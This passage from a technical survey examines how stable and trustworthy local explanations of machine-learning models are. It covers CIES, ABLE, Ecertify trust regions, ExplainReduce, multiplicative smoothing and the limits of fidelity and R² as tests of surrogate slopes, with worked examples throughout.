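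The absolute level of regularity is hard to interpret. The paper gives its range as 0 to 1, which is guaranteed only if no score is negative. But without negative scores, even unrelated explanations look fairly similar. For example, two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

### Explaining with exact scores

Another way to isolate the noise is to use an explainer that has none. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, use TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees. Their index, CIES (Credibility Index via Explanation Stability), compares an input's scores φ(x) with those of 20 slightly altered copies x′:

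CIES = 1 − [average of Σ wᵢ·|φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′)|] / [Σ wᵢ·|φᵢ(x)|]

The weight wᵢ is inversely proportional to the feature's rank, so the top feature counts twice as much as the second. Negative results become 0. A CIES of 0.95 means the weighted scores changed by 5 per cent on average. The copies add random noise to the input's numerical values, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent of each value, and keep its categories the same.

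Văduva and colleagues tested a random forest and three kinds of boosted tree ensemble on 100 inputs per data set. They also retrained each model with SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples of the rarer class to the training data.

| Model | Customer churn | Credit risk | Staff turnover | Staff turnover, with SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.954 | 0.973 | 0.936 | 0.772 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.894 | 0.808 | 0.761 |
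| LightGBM | 0.879 | 0.930 | 0.936 | 0.700 |
| CatBoost | 0.903 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.867 |

None of these changes is sampling noise. Even a linear model's Shapley values change somewhat between neighbours, because they depend on how far the input is from the average. The published algorithm scales the features before adding the noise. If the scaling sets each average to zero, as is common, 3 per cent noise changes a linear model's contributions by about 2.4 per cent, which gives a CIES of 0.976. The random forest for credit risk is close to this benchmark. XGBoost's scores for customer churn change by 15 per cent, about six times as much, so most of that change must come from bends, jumps or interactions in the model.

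Scaling first also makes the alterations smaller than a reader might expect from "3 per cent". Suppose the average income is 50,000. For an income of 60,000, the noise is then 3 per cent of the 10,000 difference from the average, or 300, instead of 3 per cent of the whole income, or 1,800.

When Văduva and colleagues varied the noise level for the churn models trained with SMOTE, LightGBM's CIES was 0.882 at 1 per cent noise and 0.761 at 10 per cent. Ten times as much noise only roughly doubled the score's distance from 1. Tree models can behave like this when many inputs lie close to a threshold, where a tiny alteration changes the prediction. Without an exact explainer, an analyst could easily mistake such jumps for sampling noise.

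They also claim that rank weighting distinguishes models better than equal weighting, because the two versions gave significantly different values in all 24 configurations. The test shows only that the values differ. For staff turnover without SMOTE, the gap between CatBoost and XGBoost is larger with equal weights (0.282, against 0.153 with rank weights).

The exact Shapley values and the repeated LIME runs are both evidence that unstable scores come from more than estimation error. But they concern different explainers, and neither shows how much of the difference between neighbours is noise for LIME with its default bins and 5,000 samples on a typical model. Văduva and colleagues also compute CIES with LIME. If LIME draws new samples for each altered copy of the input, that version of CIES mixes sampling noise with real change and needs a baseline from repeated runs on the same input.

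### Neighbour tests without a comparable baseline

ABLE, the method of Khadka and colleagues, starts with 150 random points near the input. For each point, it searches for a small change that flips the predicted class, then for another that flips it back. The two altered points form an adversarial pair. ABLE fits a logistic regression to all the pairs and uses the coefficients as the scores. These scores describe the nearest part of the decision boundary, which may be some distance from the input.

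To measure stability, Khadka and colleagues explained 100 inputs per data set and one slightly altered copy of each. They used the Jaccard index to compare the top five features in each pair of explanations, and averaged the results over ten seeds. The best of ABLE's four variants averaged 0.932, compared with 0.903 for GLIME and 0.878 for LIME. Replacing one of the five features lowers the index from 1 to 0.67, so these averages are equivalent to replacing one feature in about 20, 29 and 37 per cent of explanations, respectively.

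ABLE ranked best in 12 of the 18 combinations of data set and network, but 4 of those were ties. It beat every competitor in 8 and lost in 6, even though the count uses the best of its four variants each time. The only variant that works without the network's gradients averaged 0.901, slightly below GLIME. One data set has only six features, so any two lists of five share at least four, and the index cannot fall below 0.67.

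This experiment does not separate sampling noise from sensitivity to the alteration. For one network trained on the forest cover data, LIME's index was 0.311 and ABLE's best was 1.000. LIME's surrogate had an R² of only 0.026 there, so its scores may have been largely random, and two runs on the same input might have agreed no better. Or LIME may have been consistent at each input but sensitive to the alteration. Averaging over ten seeds makes the average more precise but does not remove the effect of noise on it. Explaining the unaltered input again with a new seed would distinguish these possibilities.

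*Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports repeated runs, but in different units from its other test. The method explains models that predict from location and other features. One linear surrogate estimates the effect of replacing features with their medians, and another estimates the effect of moving districts to different coordinates. The scores describe the average prediction for a whole city, so a "neighbour" here is a slightly larger study area.

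One test used a model of crime in Hull, adding one real neighbouring district at a time and keeping the model fixed. The rank correlation between old and new scores averaged 0.974 for features and 0.942 for districts. Over five seeds, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.012 for features and 0.00036 for districts. These standard deviations can't be subtracted from the change in rank correlation because the two measures are on different scales. Adding a district may also change which random alterations the method draws, so noise could explain some or all of the drop from 1 to 0.942 for districts. Rank correlations between the scores from the five seeds would give a baseline for this noise without any new runs.

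The tests on house prices in Seattle and ride-hailing in Chicago cannot isolate noise either, because Mohammadi and Aslansefat retrained the model for each change of area. The Seattle figures also look inconsistent. The reported fit of the location surrogate implies that the scores of its 100 areas have a standard deviation of at most about 0.001, but the standard deviation of a single area's score across seeds averages 0.0035. The two figures probably come from different set-ups.

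### Measuring the uncertainty at one input

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* asks whether repeated runs support the order of the features. The method runs an explainer 50 times on one input, estimates the distribution of each feature's scores, and compares two distributions p and q by

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance d is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The input's "k-stability" is the number of top features whose distributions are all at least 0.9 apart. Two bell curves of equal width are 0.9 apart when their averages differ by about 2.7 standard deviations. If the two features' errors are independent, a single run would then reverse their order about 3 per cent of the time.

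In tests on 50 inputs from each of four data sets, SHAP usually gave a reliable order for more features than LIME did. On two of the data sets, SHAP's scores barely varied between runs, so sampling noise could not explain any large difference between neighbours there. LIME could separate one group of features from the rest more reliably than it could order the features within that group. On a customer churn data set, for example, the top six features were clearly separated from the rest for about 60 per cent of inputs.

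A low k-stability may only mean that two features matter about equally, and an explainer that always returns the same wrong scores gets the maximum k-stability. The paper acknowledges both limits. K-stability also measures only the noise between repeated runs on the same input, but an analyst could use the same distance, d, to compare one feature's scores at two neighbouring inputs. With 5,000 samples, d for the age score would be 0 between ages 31 and 39 and almost exactly 1 between ages 39 and 41. With 50 samples, d between ages 39 and 41 would fall to about 0.8.

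Repeated runs cannot reveal sampling noise when the explainer always uses the same data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (Ahn, Grana and colleagues, 2023) covers the case in which an analyst has only a fixed set of inputs and predictions and cannot query the black box. Ahn and colleagues fit a polynomial to the m points nearest to the input and use its slopes at the input as the scores. They then refit the polynomial to random subsets of those points, perhaps 1,000 times, and take the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the slopes as the uncertainty interval. This resampling method, called the bootstrap, could also reveal uncertainty in DLIME's scores that repeated runs cannot show.

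Ordinary regression intervals assume that the surrogate has the right form and that its errors are random noise. As Visani and colleagues noted for OptiLIME, the black box adds no such noise. The slopes therefore differ between adequate subsets only because the surrogate has the wrong form. In simulations with a known function, the bootstrap intervals of Ahn and colleagues balanced narrowness and coverage of the true value better than ordinary regression intervals or a Bayesian method did.

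The bootstrap does not capture an error that all the subsets share. In the bank model with the bend, the correct income slope for applicant A, who has an income of 0.55, is 0.1. A straight line fitted to incomes spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.65 has a slope of 0.225. As more points are added, the interval narrows around 0.225 and eventually excludes 0.1. Ahn and colleagues avoid the term "confidence interval" because a nominal 95 per cent interval need not contain the true slope 95 per cent of the time when the surrogate has the wrong form.

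Comparing neighbours by whether their intervals overlap would also be unreliable, because nearby inputs share many data points and therefore much of their error. A better method would be to draw one random subset of the data, compute both inputs' scores from it, record the difference, and repeat. The recorded differences then give an interval for the difference between the neighbours.

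## Whether an explanation made for one input holds for its neighbours

An analyst who recomputes the explanation for every neighbour has to separate sampling noise from real change. Reusing one explanation avoids this problem because the slopes stay the same, but the analyst then needs to know how far from the original input the surrogate still predicts well. MASALA and LINEX build new explanations with this in mind. The analyst can also measure how far from the input an existing LIME or SHAP explanation holds.

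### The largest cube around an input

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest cube around an input in which the carried-over surrogate still has acceptable fidelity. They measure fidelity at a single point z as

F(z) = 1 − |f(z) − gₓ(z)|

where f is the black box and gₓ is the surrogate for input x. A value of 1 means that the two predictions agree exactly. The analyst sets a threshold θ and looks for the largest w such that

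F(z) ≥ θ for every z whose features all lie within w of their values in x

These points form a cube with half-width w, which Dhurandhar and colleagues call a trust region. Their method needs only the black-box model's predictions, and it works with any explanation that can make predictions for other inputs.

In the bank model with the bend, applicant A has an income of 0.55 and a correct income slope of 0.1. A surrogate with the correct slopes for A is exact at every income above 0.5. Below 0.5, its error grows by 0.8 for each unit that income falls. With θ = 0.75, which allows an error of 0.25, the surrogate stays acceptable down to an income of 0.19, so w is 0.36. Applicant B, with an income of 0.45, is well inside this cube, although B's correct income slope is 0.9. B's surrogate stays acceptable over the same distance in the other direction. By this standard, each applicant's explanation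 holds for the other, even at θ = 0.95, although their income slopes differ by a factor of nine. The possible error in a carried-over slope depends on the width of the cube as well as on θ.

A threshold of 0.75 is lenient when the predictions are probabilities. If a model's predictions all lie between 0.3 and 0.7, a surrogate that always predicts 0.5 and gives every feature a slope of zero has a fidelity of at least 0.8 everywhere, so its trust region has no limit.

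### Searching for the cube

A cube contains infinitely many points, so no finite number of queries can check it completely. The search algorithm, Ecertify, instead samples points in the cube. If every sampled point meets the threshold, Ecertify accepts the cube and tries a larger one, usually twice as wide. If a point fails, its distance from the input becomes an upper limit on the half-width, and Ecertify next tries the half-width midway between the last accepted one and that limit.

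Suppose only income varies for applicant A and the search starts with a half-width of 0.1. Ecertify accepts 0.1 and 0.2, then tries 0.4 and finds a failure at a distance of 0.38. It then accepts 0.29, 0.335 and 0.358, approaching the true value of 0.3625. Each round samples only the shell between the last accepted cube and the new one. In the experiments, the search stopped after at most ten rounds.

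Dhurandhar and colleagues propose three ways to spend a budget of Q queries on one cube:

- The uniform strategy samples Q points at random and checks whether the lowest fidelity meets the threshold.
- The uniform incremental strategy works in about log₂ Q passes. In each pass it scatters twice as many random centres as before and samples a small cloud of points around every centre.
- The adaptive incremental strategy also samples around random centres, but it then drops the half of the centres whose clouds had the better fidelity and samples more around the others, until one centre remains. This concentrates the queries where a failure is most likely.

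On artificial data, the uniform strategy worked well up to about 100 features, the incremental one at about 1,000 and the adaptive one at 10,000. Dhurandhar and colleagues also adapted a general-purpose optimiser to the same task. With 10,000 features and 10,000 queries per cube, the optimiser took 4,385 seconds, compared with 88 for the adaptive strategy and 5 for the uniform one. All came within about 11 per cent of the correct half-width.

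### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee concerns the gap between the lowest fidelity that the search has sampled and the lowest fidelity anywhere in the cube. For uniform sampling,

P(gap ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−Q·p)

where p is the share of the sampled region in which fidelity is within ε of the lowest value. If a cube's worst point falls short of the threshold by ε or more, the chance that the search accepts the cube anyway is at most exp(−Q·p). With 1,000 queries this is under 0.005 per cent if p is 1 per cent. If p is 0.01 per cent, the limit rises to 90 per cent, which is hardly a guarantee.

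The value of p is not known in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled fidelities. But samples cannot reveal a region of poor fidelity if none of them fall in it. The worst points often lie in the corners of the cube, which take up a tiny share of its volume when there are many features. With ten features, the corner where every feature is in the top fifth of its range is about a ten-millionth of the volume.

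Random sampling can miss the points where a surrogate fails, as the test on artificial data shows. Near the explained input, the model has a slope of 1 for every feature, and the surrogate has a slope of 0.75. The error is therefore a quarter of the sum of the features' signed distances from the input, and it is largest in the two corners where all features are at their highest or all at their lowest. With 100 features, the cube's correct half-width is 0.01. If the cube is three times too wide, fidelity drops to 0.25 in those corners. But at a random point the positive and negative distances mostly cancel, and the chance that the point fails the threshold is roughly one in 100 million, so ten thousand uniform samples would almost certainly include no failing point.

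Yet the uniform strategy returned the right answer, an average half-width of 0.01. This may be due more to a cautious rule in the search than to finding the worst points. When a point fails, Ecertify sets the new upper limit to the smallest of the point's feature distances that exceeds the last accepted half-width. The largest distance would be enough to exclude the point, since any cube with a smaller half-width leaves it out. If the first cube has a half-width of 1, the smallest of 100 random distances averages about 0.01, which happens to be the correct half-width in this test. Dhurandhar and colleagues report that when they used the largest or the average distance instead, the search overestimated the half-width in high dimensions.

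The search can do without luck if the analyst knows how steep the black box is. If its prediction changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the surrogate is exact at x, then fidelity is at least θ at every point within a distance of

(1 − θ) / (‖wₓ‖ + L)

where ‖wₓ‖ is the length of the surrogate's list of slopes. For applicant A, L is 0.95 and the list has a length of 0.32, so the distance is 0.20. Applicant B is only 0.10 away, and the result is certain without a single query. For most black boxes, though, L is unknown or very large.

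Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that the half-width can be wrong in any particular case and can vary from run to run, so they recommend averaging several runs or using more queries. A cube also contains inputs that could never occur. A's cube includes debts down to −0.16, and a failure among these impossible applicants would shrink the region even if the surrogate worked for every real applicant. As one remedy, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest searching in a compressed representation of the data, where a cube corresponds to a more natural set of inputs.

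The shape of the region matters in later work too. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) separates a surrogate's average error over a whole neighbourhood from its error on inputs for which it predicts the same value as for the explained input. The second quantity is called relevance error. If R is the relevance error, A the event that an input has this same surrogate prediction, and D the average error on the other inputs, the overall error is

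P(A)·R + (1 − P(A))·D

With P(A) = 0.1, R = 0.02 and D = 0.5, the overall error is 0.45. A surrogate can therefore be very accurate, in this sense, for the inputs most like x and still fail for most of x's neighbours.

### Credit applicants inside and outside the cube

An explanation can have high fidelity at a neighbour even if one recomputed there would give different scores, as A and B show. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested this on HELOC, a 23-feature data set on home-equity credit lines, using boosted trees as the black box. They chose 22 applicants whose regions did not overlap, explained each with LIME, and certified the explanations at θ = 0.75 with the adaptive strategy. They then recomputed LIME explanations for applicants inside each region and for 100 random applicants outside it, and compared these with the region's certified explanation.

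| Agreement with the certified explanation | Inside the region | Outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top five features in common | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Rank correlation of the features | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The standard errors are about 0.02, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance. But both are modest. Explanations inside the region shared an average of 4.25 of their top five features with the certified explanation, compared with 3.85 for those outside. Two lists of five features drawn at random from the 23 would share 1.1 on average. Most of the agreement therefore holds across the whole data set, presumably because the model relies on much the same features for everyone. By either measure, agreement inside the region is about a third of the way from the level outside it to perfect agreement.

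Even this third may have little to do with certification. Applicants inside a region are closer to its centre than random applicants are, and closer applicants probably get more similar explanations with or without certification. Comparing applicants just inside the boundary with others just outside it would separate the effect of certification from that of distance. The test also has no baseline for how much explanations of the same applicant vary between runs, so sampling noise could account for some of the disagreement inside the region.

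"Inside" also seems to have a looser meaning here than in the definition of the cube. Dhurandhar and colleagues used the setting from their test of query savings, which counts an applicant as covered if the top 60 per cent of that applicant's features, as ranked by LIME, fall within the cube's limits. That is 14 of the 23 features. The other nine can have any value, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to these applicants.

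Dhurandhar and colleagues relaxed the condition because the strict one leaves almost nobody to compare. When they required 80 per cent of the features to be within the limits, the regions covered almost no applicants except the ones at their centres. This is largely because few applicants match on many features at once. If each feature of a random applicant had a 70 per cent chance of being within the limits, independently of the others, about 47 of 7,000 applicants would match on 14 given features, but only 2 would match on all 23. The data set has fewer than 7,000 training records, and they expect better coverage where the data are denser.

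A region certified only for fidelity can also contain a sharp change in the correct scores. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes jointly certifying a lower limit on the explanation's faithfulness and an upper limit on how fast it changes, measured with a local Lipschitz estimate. The Lipschitz ratio between A and B is 8, so an upper limit below 8 would exclude the bend between them.

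### Reusing explanations to save queries

An analyst needs fewer explanations if each one holds for many inputs. Dhurandhar and colleagues picked a random HELOC applicant, generated and certified an explanation, removed everyone it covered, and repeated this until nobody was left. They needed about a tenth as many explanations as there were applicants, and used 80 per cent fewer queries. The explanations' average fidelity for the applicants they covered stayed above 0.75. This check is better evidence for reuse than the certificate, because it measures fidelity for applicants who fall outside the strict cube. The figures exclude a few applicants for whom LIME's surrogate did not reach 0.75 even at the input it explained.

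The share of queries saved depends on how many each original explanation uses. The 80 per cent figure assumes LIME's default of 5,000, but the settings listed for the tabular experiments use 1,000. Suppose that one applicant in ten needs an explanation and that certifying it takes another 5,000 queries. The total is then 20 per cent of the queries needed to explain everyone at 5,000 each, but 60 per cent at 1,000 each.

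### Why LIME's regions were wider than SHAP's

The experiments also compared half-widths for LIME and KernelSHAP on HELOC, a medical data set on heart rhythms and two collections of photographs, with five typical inputs from each. LIME's regions were usually much wider. According to Dhurandhar and colleagues, this is because SHAP's surrogate is exact at the explained input but quickly loses accuracy away from it, whereas LIME's is less accurate at the input but stays above the threshold farther from it. For one HELOC applicant, LIME's fidelity at the input was 0.87, and LIME emphasised the average age of the applicant's accounts and the number of satisfactory ones. SHAP ranked an external risk estimate first, and its explanation was more informative for this applicant but held over a smaller region. For another applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the input, so it had no trust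 region, while SHAP had one.

Part of the difference may come from how the comparison treats SHAP. Shapley values are contributions, and the researchers had to convert them into slopes to predict for other inputs. The natural conversion divides each contribution by the feature's distance from its reference value, here the average in the training data, and this distance is small for a feature close to its average. If a boosted tree's prediction jumps near the average income, an applicant 0.01 above it might have an income contribution of 0.1. The converted slope would be 10, so an income difference of only 0.025 would change the surrogate's prediction by 0.25. A narrow region would then result from the conversion rather than the Shapley values.

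LIME's results for photographs are doubtful for a different reason. To save time, Dhurandhar and colleagues used only 100 LIME samples per image in one collection and 10 in the other. Scores from 10 samples are mostly noise. If the ridge penalty pushes them close to zero, the surrogate is nearly constant and can have a wide region wherever the model's prediction barely changes. The half-width is therefore a poor way to rank explanation methods unless the analyst also checks that the scores are informative.

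### A few surrogates for many inputs

Ecertify uses its queries on artificial points. An analyst with a data set can instead apply every surrogate to every real input and record the error. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) does this to reduce hundreds of surrogates to a handful.

They started from an observation about SLISEMAP, an earlier method that draws a data set as a map on which inputs with similar surrogates lie close together. For most inputs, the surrogate of any neighbour on the map could replace their own with almost no loss of fidelity. This suggests that many surrogates are redundant, but it does not imply that inputs with similar features can share one, because SLISEMAP groups inputs by which surrogates fit them.

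ExplainReduce begins with a table of losses, where Lᵢⱼ is the loss of surrogate i on input j. The loss is the squared error for numerical predictions, and a distance between the two sets of class probabilities for classifiers. Four applicants to the bank with the bend, all with the same debt, illustrate this. Their table gives absolute errors instead, to keep the numbers simple.

| Surrogate | Income 0.20 | Income 0.45 (B) | Income 0.55 (A) | Income 0.80 |
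|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted for B, income slope 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Fitted for A, income slope 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

For a set of surrogates S and a tolerance ε, coverage is

C(S, ε) = share of inputs j with min over i in S of Lᵢⱼ ≤ ε

With a tolerance of 0.05, either surrogate alone covers three of the four applicants, and the two together cover all four. Adding the surrogates for the applicants at 0.20 and 0.80 would not increase coverage.

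Finding the best small set is hard by brute force, since there are about 255 billion ways to choose five surrogates from 500. ExplainReduce uses a greedy search instead. It takes the surrogate that covers the most inputs, then the one that covers the most of those remaining, and continues until it has k of them. A new surrogate can only add inputs that the set doesn't cover yet, so its benefit shrinks as the set grows. From this property, a classic result of 1978 gives

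greedy coverage ≥ [1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ] × best possible coverage with k surrogates

The factor is 0.67 for k = 5 and never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The guarantee is relative to the best possible coverage, so if no five surrogates cover more than half of the inputs, the greedy five might cover only a third. In practice the search does much better. When Seppäläinen and colleagues chose sets of five from 100 LIME explanations on four data sets, the greedy sets reached 97 to 99 per cent of the best possible coverage on average.

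Two other versions give the greedy search a different objective. One minimises the average loss, with a similar guarantee of achieving at least 63 per cent of the largest possible improvement over a starting loss. The other gives equal weight to coverage and loss reduction.

### How far five surrogates go

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on 12 data sets, including air quality, used-car prices, molecules and spam, with several kinds of black box and explanation method. They started with 500 surrogates and measured the error on new inputs. A new input has no surrogate of its own, so they used the one assigned to the nearest training input. On most of the data sets, about five surrogates gave an error close to that of the full 500, and sometimes lower, and adding more changed little. Surrogates chosen at random did worse than those chosen by any of the greedy versions, and maximising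 coverage alone gave larger errors than the two versions that take the loss into account.

Even the full set of 500 surrogates relies on carried-over explanations here, because each new input gets the surrogate fitted for its nearest neighbour alone. The greedy search favours surrogates that predict well for many inputs and discards those that fit only their own. Five surrogates chosen this way can outperform all 500, which suggests that some surrogates carry over badly even to the nearest new input, and that one from further away can do better.

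The small sets were less impressive where the full set was itself a poor standard. On the Adult income data, matching the full set of 500 local surrogates means little, because a single linear model for the whole data set had a lower error on new inputs. That model was, however, within the tolerance for only about 60 per cent of inputs. Seppäläinen and colleagues make a similar point about LORE, which explains predictions with decision rules. Its rules predict so weakly that a very small selection performs as well as the full set.

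Coverage can also make a set of surrogates look better than it is. It uses whichever surrogate predicts best for each input, so a larger set has more chances to get a prediction right by accident. In the table above, both surrogates are within tolerance for A, but the coverage figure does not show that one has the wrong slope. The inputs assigned to a surrogate may not form a region either. ExplainReduce ignores where inputs lie when it assigns surrogates, which Seppäläinen and colleagues name as its main limitation, so two near neighbours can get different scores. The researchers also suggest that an input may be an outlier if it needs a different surrogate from similar inputs.

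To check neighbours directly, they apply the surrogate for each input to the five nearest inputs and average the loss:

instability = average of Lᵢⱼ over all inputs i and their five nearest neighbours j

Small sets also matched the full set on instability. Despite its name, instability measures how well an explanation made for one input fits the model at a neighbouring input, not whether recomputed scores would agree. For example, applying B's surrogate to A adds a squared error of only 0.0016, even though the correct income slopes for the two inputs are 0.9 and 0.1.

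Two examples provide some evidence about the scores themselves. In an artificial data set with four clusters, each following its own linear formula, ExplainReduce reduced a set of SmoothGrad explanations to four surrogates. Their coefficients closely matched the true formulas, and most new inputs got the right surrogate. The second example was a random forest that distinguishes particle jets produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. Four surrogates, chosen from 500, agreed with what physicists expect. For instance, one gave large positive coefficients to two measures of a jet's width, and gluon jets tend to be wider. Agreement with physics is weaker evidence than agreement with a known formula, because the forest may have learned something different from the physics.

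ExplainReduce also requires fewer queries. LIME makes 5,000 queries per explanation by default, so explaining all 48,842 Adult records would take 244 million. Explaining 500 of them takes 2.5 million, and the table of losses then needs only one prediction per record.

### Neighbours made by revealing more of the input

For images and text, hiding or showing parts of the input is more natural than slightly changing every feature. Analysts therefore often explain a prediction with a shortlist, keeping the patches or words with the highest scores and hiding the rest. If the shortlist contains what the model relied on, the model should make the same prediction from it as from the full input. The prediction should also stay the same for the shortlist's neighbours, which are versions of the input with a few more parts visible.

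Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, studied when a model can guarantee that its prediction won't change if features are added to an explanation's shortlist. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, call the strict version hard stability. A shortlist is hard-stable with radius r if the predicted class stays the same no matter which extra features the analyst reveals, up to r of them. In one of their examples, an image network recognises a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME selects, but predicts a coral reef after the analyst reveals three particular extra patches. This shortlist is therefore hard-stable only up to a radius of 2.

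One unlucky combination is enough to break hard stability, however rare it is. The photograph has 196 patches, of which the shortlist contains a quarter, or 49. There are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three of the others. Jin and colleagues therefore define soft stability by a stability rate:

τᵣ = P(the predicted class stays the same), for a random choice of up to r extra features

Every combination is equally likely. Since large combinations far outnumber small ones, 98 per cent of the choices for r = 3 reveal exactly three patches.

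The sickness model from Lundberg and Lee gives a score of 5 for fever or cough alone and 2 for both. If a score above 3 counts as "sick" and the shortlist contains only fever, the prediction is "sick". Revealing the cough lowers the score to 2 and changes the prediction, so the shortlist is not hard-stable even at radius 1. τ₁ is ½ because revealing nothing and revealing the cough are equally likely, and only the first keeps the prediction.

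The original method of Xue and colleagues, called multiplicative smoothing, makes the guarantee possible by changing the model. The analyst hides features at random, keeping each with probability λ, and averages the model's predictions over many such versions of the input. The averaged model reacts less to any single feature, so the analyst can calculate a limit on how much a few extra features can change its output. But the guarantee extends only to a radius of 1/(2λ), so a radius of 2 requires hiding three quarters of the features on average. That much smoothing reduces accuracy, and the guarantee applies only to the smoothed model.

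Jin and colleagues leave the model alone and estimate the stability rate by sampling. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, they need

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples, however many features the input has. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 738. The same approach gives a cheaper check of hard stability. If the prediction survives in 59 out of 59 random trials, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of the combinations would change it. This is much weaker than hard stability itself. For the turtle's three extra patches, 5 per cent still leaves room for about 26,000 harmful combinations.

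Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raises the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. We can write the model as a sum of terms, each of which switches on when all the features in some set are visible. When features are hidden at random, a set of m features stays fully visible with probability λᵐ, so smoothing multiplies its term by λᵐ. With λ = 0.5, an effect that needs three features together shrinks to an eighth of its size. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and their lower limit on the stability rate by λ. With λ = 0.5, a limit of 0.8 rises to 0.9.

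The experiments covered 2,000 photographs and 10,653 short texts from Twitter, and each shortlist contained the top quarter of the features. For the image models, the shortlists from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those from two gradient-based methods, and every method did better than a random shortlist. These rates are averages, and individual images differed. In one photograph, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same patches, yet SHAP's shortlist was clearly more stable at radius 2. For RoBERTa, a language model, the explanation methods were hard to tell apart.

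A shortlist can have a high stability rate without being right. A model that predicts the same class for every input has a rate of 1 with any shortlist, which is why the random baseline matters. The rate also depends only on which features make the shortlist, so doubling a shortlisted patch's score or reversing the order of the top ten would not change it.

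## Whether a surrogate that predicts well scores the features correctly

A surrogate carried over to a neighbour can predict well there and still have the wrong slope, as in the example of applicants A and B. The fidelity threshold and the width of the region together limit how wrong the slope can be.

### How far fidelity limits the slopes

Suppose that the black box is exactly linear over a cube of half-width w around the input x, with slopes β₁ to β_d. The surrogate has slopes α₁ to α_d and agrees with the black box at x. At another point z in the cube, the two predictions differ by

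|f(z) − g(z)| = |Σ (βᵢ − αᵢ)·(zᵢ − xᵢ)|

No feature can be further than w from its value in x. The difference is therefore largest in the corner where every feature has moved the full distance in the direction that adds to the error:

largest error = w · Σ |βᵢ − αᵢ|

Fidelity is at least θ throughout the cube only if this error is at most 1 − θ, which gives

Σ |βᵢ − αᵢ| ≤ (1 − θ) / w

With θ = 0.75 and w = 0.1, a surrogate's slopes can differ from the model's by up to 2.5 in total and still pass the test. If the model has one feature with a slope of +1, a surrogate with a slope of −1 differs by 2. Its fidelity never falls below 0.8 in the cube, so it passes even though its slope has the wrong sign.

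Dhurandhar and colleagues' artificial test of Ecertify, their search for trust regions, confirms the formula. The model's slope is 1 for each of d features and the surrogate's is 0.75, so the differences add up to d/4. With θ = 0.75, the limit holds for w up to 1/d, which is the optimal half-width they give.

High fidelity over a wider cube constrains the slopes more tightly. It guarantees that the surrogate gets the sign of a feature's slope β right once the half-width w exceeds (1 − θ)/|β|. Applicant A's correct income slope is 0.1, so at θ = 0.75 the half-width would have to exceed 2.5, although incomes only run from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.99 a half-width just over 0.1 would be enough, but the slope of the bank's model changes 0.05 below A's income, so the model is not linear over that cube and the guarantee does not apply.

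R² is a stricter test, because it compares the error with how much the black box's predictions vary. If the features are independent and equally spread out, a linear surrogate of a linear model has

R² = 1 − Σ (βᵢ − αᵢ)² / Σ βᵢ²

The surrogate with the reversed slope has an R² of −3, so nobody would accept it. But a surrogate that predicts well can still give a weak feature the wrong sign. If the correct slopes are 1 and 0.1, a surrogate with slopes of 1 and −0.1 has an R² of 0.96.

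### Equally good surrogates with different scores

When features are correlated, even a high R² does not identify the features that matter. Suppose the bank's model uses income with a slope of 1 and ignores savings, and the two features are equally spread out with correlation ρ. A surrogate that shifts an amount a of the slope from income to savings has

R² = 1 − 2a²(1 − ρ)

The table shows the result for a correlation of 0.98.

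| Income slope | Savings slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.91 |

All five surrogates meet the R² target of 0.9 used to test OptiLIME, but they rank the features differently. The last one also reverses the sign for income.

Ordinary least squares would still find the correct slopes here, because the model is exactly linear and the correlation is less than 1. But ridge regression with a small penalty, a tenth of the features' variance, gives income a slope of 0.56 and savings a slope of 0.39, with an R² of 0.99. It gets the slopes wrong because its penalty is lower for two medium coefficients than for one large one.

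LIME for tables avoids the problem by sampling every feature independently. But it queries the model about applicants who may not exist, such as people with very high incomes and no savings, and the model may behave differently for them. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, tested a deliberately deceptive model of reoffending that used only race for inputs that looked real and an unrelated column for the rest. KernelSHAP, which mixes the features of different people, attributed some of the model's output to the unrelated column. A version that drew the replacement values from similar people attributed a larger share to race.

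Methods that fit a surrogate to real records, such as DLIME and MASALA, avoid these artificial applicants but face the correlation problem.

### Scores for features the model ignores nearby

A surrogate can also describe the wrong part of the model. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) used LIME to explain a random forest that separates two interlocking half-moons. For three inputs, they measured how well the surrogate reproduced the forest's decisions inside circles of different sizes. It did worse in small circles than in large ones, even though a local surrogate is meant to fit small regions. They think this happens because features with an effect across the whole data set hide those that matter only nearby. When they sampled around the closest point of the decision boundary instead, average local fidelity on credit data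 rose from 0.67 to 0.85.

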